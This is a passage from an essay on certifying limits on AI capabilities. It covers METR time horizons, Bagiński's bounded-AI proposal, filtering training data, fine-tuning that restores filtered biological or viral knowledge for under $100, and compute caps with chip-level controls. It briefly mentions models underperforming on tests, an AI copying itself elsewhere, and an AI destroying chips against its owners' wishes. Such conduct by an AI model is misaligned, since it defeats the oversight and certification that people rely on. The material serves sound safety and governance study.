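METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip explains how it is calculated. Researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version.

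In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. At the original rate, time horizons would double in the four months for which Google DeepMind extended its case to Gemini's successors. They would grow by a factor of

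$$2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$$

in the six months of the payment agent's certificate. Other abilities may grow faster or slower, but an issuer who tests a model now and certifies its successors would need some such allowance for growth.

A time horizon is not itself a ceiling, because models also complete some tasks that are longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a time horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

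$$P(t) = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

If a system's time horizon were 24 hours, it would complete half of all tasks that take a person 24 hours and a ninth of those that take 192 hours. Its chance of success would fall to 1 in 10,000 only for tasks that take a person about 240,000 hours, or 120 years of full-time work. Nobody could test the system on tasks that long, so an issuer would have to extrapolate the curve far beyond the data.

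Frontier abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results show only that its limit lies beyond these tasks. Testers then have to design longer ones, and skilled people may have to spend days on each to establish how long it takes.

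Longer tasks with checkable answers still leave out work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These failures are evidence about current models, but they could have the same explanations as any other failure. Testers may also disagree about whether a model has failed when success is a matter of opinion.

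Developers can supplement such tests with evidence from their own use of a model, but outsiders may be unable to check it. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than the Gemini reviewers had. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A buyer who relied on a certificate issued in this way would know which interpretation the issuer had chosen but couldn't judge whether it was right.

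## A ceiling built in: narrow training and limits on compute

Tests on a finished model seldom establish a ceiling, so developers could try to build one in. They could train a model only on what its job requires, or limit the computing power used to train it. An issuer could then rely on records of how the developers made the model, which the model can't distort by underperforming on a test.

### The Goldilocks zone

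Mateusz Bagiński, in *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), sets out a proposal from Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. A "bounded AI" can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, and even there its effects obey certain constraints. An AI is "unbounded" if nobody can justify an upper limit on its ability that would rule out catastrophe. A harmless system could therefore count as unbounded for lack of evidence, and a cautious certificate issuer would treat it that way.

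In the proposal, each ability is a separate dimension. Some combinations of abilities would let a system cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. The "Goldilocks zone" consists of weaker combinations that might still deliver much of what people hope to gain from superintelligence. (Goldilocks' law, from the theory of quantilizers, concerns how hard an agent optimizes.) A system in the zone would have uneven abilities, such as great skill at chemistry but little at persuasion. Bagiński conjectures that such systems could provide the main benefits, but leaves open whether the zone exists.

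Developers would describe each system by how large its effects can be and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. One of the proposal's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. Its description might read as follows.

| | How large are the effects? | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | A reaction could damage equipment or produce a harmful compound | A person or a conventional program checks each experiment before it starts |
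| Outside the laboratory | A harmful drug could reach patients | Long trials on animals and people come first, and doctors can stop them |

The limits outside the domain need to be stricter, because people have less control there. Interruptibility is a second layer of protection when the developers aren't sure the limits hold. It works only if people notice harmful effects and can act before those effects become unacceptable. A clerk would have time to notice if the payment agent slightly overpaid a supplier every week, but if the agent emptied the reserves, the money could be gone within seconds.

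Bagiński's example of an existing bounded AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It is very useful to biologists and won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own. AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence and returns a structure, and its training gave it no opportunity to learn persuasion or hacking. An auditor could confirm most of this from its training data and output format.

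The proposal's other examples are much harder to certify. The laboratory assistant has to read scientific papers, browse the web and design experiments, but must not be good at understanding human psychology or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A programming agent must be unable to introduce security flaws deliberately, yet any programmer who knows how to prevent a flaw also knows how to create one. Bagiński calls a domain "high-risk" if its useful and harmful abilities are this hard to separate. He admits that such domains are common and include medical research and software that people's lives depend on. The proposal also excludes some domains, such as alignment research as a whole, because people understand them too poorly to set limits.

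### Services and specialists

Eric Drexler made a related proposal in 2019 for "AI services". As Bagiński summarizes them, these services deliver bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, would finish one document and stop. Drexler argued that people could get superhuman performance at almost any task by combining services, without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals.

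Each service resembles Yudkowsky's task-directed genie, and an issuer could check its time and resources in the same way. The combination is harder to certify because, as Wang and Spera show, limits on separate systems need not limit what they can do together. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also favours combining narrow components, some of them conventional software, into a system that is general only as a whole. Aguirre wants the components to communicate in ways that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. That would help people notice a dangerous combination, but someone would still have to work out which combinations are dangerous.

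Microsoft used similar language in November 2025, when it announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". It described systems that would far surpass people in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, while remaining under human control. This is a goal for developers and not yet a limit that anyone could certify. A diagnostic system built on a general-purpose language model would have a narrow job but broad abilities, like the AI that prescribes acne creams in Utah.

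When Bagiński wrote in early 2025, the best models still had surprising gaps. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses optimally, and the company's Deep Research tool failed to add four-digit numbers. Nobody had designed these gaps, and Bagiński warned that they might not last. Models have since improved quickly on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and had reached 174 by November. A single score can hide weak spots, but developers can't count on a frontier model to be weak in the areas where they want it to be, so they would have to create those weaknesses deliberately.

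### Leaving knowledge out

One way to narrow a model's training is to remove hazardous material from the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to be ignorant of topics related to biological weapons by filtering the training data in two stages.

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further review.
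2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions that measured hazardous knowledge without offering a choice of answers. Their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

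O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text. Developers' usual safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, tend to fail after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid another safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

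The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it. They did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. Adding a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But none of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

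O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a text can also read it without an AI. That reply is fair if the danger is that a model will recite facts, but weaker if the model can explain a difficult paper to a novice or combine the findings of twenty papers. An issuer who certified that a model "does not know" something would therefore have certified a limit on its memory, but not on what it could do with a search engine. The two kinds of limit can support each other, though. A containment layer that keeps the payment agent off the web would also stop it from looking up what its developers filtered out.

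### Filtering gets stronger with size

These experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a biology article with one medical sentence could lose only that sentence.

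To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering, an unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less computing. For filtering whole documents, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with the size of the model. The largest filtered models scored at about the level of chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters with a different method. They added a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and trained it mainly on text about that subject. Removing a module reduced the model's knowledge of that subject about as much as filtering the text out of the training data would have. One training run could then supply a version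 with virology for approved laboratories and a version without it for everyone else. An issuer would have to check that the public version lacked the module, because switching a module off only restricts permission to use it.

These results are good evidence that developers can separate some kinds of knowledge, but skills may be much harder to separate. Medicine has its own vocabulary, which a filter can recognise, whereas examples of persuasion appear in novels, advertisements, court records and ordinary email. Models can also learn from small amounts of data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from the few French phrases in its English training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter, and whether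 larger models will need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. A model that reasons well enough might also work out a missing fact from the ones it has.

### The price of putting it back

A model's resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is a limited safeguard, because that much fine-tuning costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would take about ten hours on a single data-centre chip and cost about $50. They conclude that someone with suitable data could undo the filter for less than $100.

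In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As with language models, filtering reduced performance on the removed data more in the larger models and left performance on other proteins largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was at most about $80 even for the largest model.

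Developers can make a removed capability harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore this ability, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from a factor of 3 in their smallest model to 20 in their largest. The method also reduced performance in biology, though much less than in medicine.

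Even the higher figure is only as much text as fifteen or twenty novels. (It isn't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether the model could answer questions about biological threats.) For an open-weight model, an issuer could therefore certify a minimum cost of restoring an ability, but not that the ability is absent. If that cost is $80, the model's safety depends mainly on whether attackers have the right data and know how to use it. Filtering is more useful if the developer keeps the weights secure, because outsiders then can't fine-tune the model freely.

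### Thresholds and caps

Filtering leaves most of a model's abilities alone. Limits on computing power, or "compute", are meant to restrain all of them at once. Developers measure the compute used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training data, so training it took about 2 × 10²² operations.

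The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may still train and sell the model, so the threshold determines which models must be tested but doesn't limit their abilities.

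A cap would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of one. Aguirre proposes capping both the total compute behind any output and the speed at which a system runs, so that AI becomes neither too powerful nor too fast. The strictest of the detailed plans, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from MIRI's governance researchers. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and monitors medium-sized ones.

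| | Compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties for the developer |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Report to a regulator |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues set their cap low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. The cap would have made it illegal to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

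Compute is easier to verify than ability. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, and a large training run needs thousands of chips. Aguirre would build the controls into the chips themselves, using cryptography like that in a modern phone:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km.
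- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip that isn't on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- A chip could stop working after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence.
- Chips could produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and compute behind a model.

The record would be useful to an issuer even without a cap, because an auditor could use it to confirm that a developer had trained a model on filtered data.

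Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first. Governments would track down existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the cluster would take two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold but four years to reach the cap.

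A cap on compute doesn't exclude every dangerous system. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold needed only about 1/100,000 of the compute used for GPT-4, and that an expert system for virology might deserve strict regulation even if it were narrow and passive. By the estimate above, the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, too few to require monitoring even under the strictest plan. A cap on new training also doesn't affect models that already exist. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be much more intrusive.

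### A cap that loosens by itself

The greatest weakness of a cap is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. A run of *C* operations after *t* years then achieves as much as a run of

$$C \times 3^{t}$$

operations would have achieved at the start. After two years, the same compute buys what nine times as much bought before. The table applies this to the draft treaty's limits.

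| Years | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth at the original efficiency | Cap needed to hold ability constant | Equivalent limit on unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | A fifth of a chip |

After two years, a legal training run could produce a better model than gpt-oss-120b, which the treaty would originally have banned. After a little over four years, a run too small to need monitoring would match the largest run that was legal at the start. Regulators could lower the cap every year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it undesirable anyway.

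They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more efficient, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, which would make enforcement easier. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

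That average may already be out of date. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models. These models do extra computing while they answer, so a cap on training compute alone would leave part of the gain unrestricted. Aguirre's limit on operating speed would restrict some of that part.

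Some of the faster progress in ability may come from larger training runs, which a cap would prevent, rather than from faster growth in efficiency. But a regulator couldn't safely assume that efficiency would keep growing only threefold each year. If it grew tenfold each year, an unmonitored run would match the original cap after two years.

An issuer could certify that a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train, and that statement would always remain true. But the model's abilities also depend on when developers trained it, on what data and with which methods. The issuer would still need to test whether those abilities were as limited as the compute figure suggested.

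### Strong enough to matter, weak enough to be safe

Yudkowsky doubts that anything in the Goldilocks zone would solve the larger problem. He calls an act "pivotal" if it decisively changes the strategic situation, for instance by preventing anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. In 2022 he argued that nobody had found a pivotal act that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous. His example of a strong enough act is destroying all the world's graphics chips. An AI that could do that against the owners' wishes could also do a great deal of harm.

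A reader of Bagiński's post similarly worried that even if the leading companies were satisfied with bounded systems, others would eventually build more powerful ones. The reader therefore thought a bounded AI should aim at a pivotal act. Ideally, it would reason very well in one narrow field without being able to work out how to take over the world, but at present it seems hard to get the first ability without the second.

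Bagiński replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are available, and that changing this might be possible but not easy. If bounded systems could cure diseases and earn large profits, companies would have less reason to race toward unbounded ones. Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of AGI, because scientists with powerful tools could make many of the same discoveries, if more slowly. Aguirre would use liability law to strengthen the incentive. Developers of systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even if they weren't negligent, while developers of narrow, weak or passive systems could qualify for milder rules.

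Under this reply, governments take the decisive step, so no AI has to perform a pivotal act. That answers Yudkowsky's argument only if governments act, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement didn't exist. Valuable narrow systems might make a cap easier to accept, but they could also fail to compete with general ones. An agent that can do any office job is worth more to most companies than one that can only pay invoices, and a company that gives up the general agent loses that extra value while its rivals may not.

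The objection is much weaker against a certificate for a single system. To be useful, the payment agent only has to pay suppliers, not change the strategic situation. A small model with little knowledge of hacking might do this job well enough.
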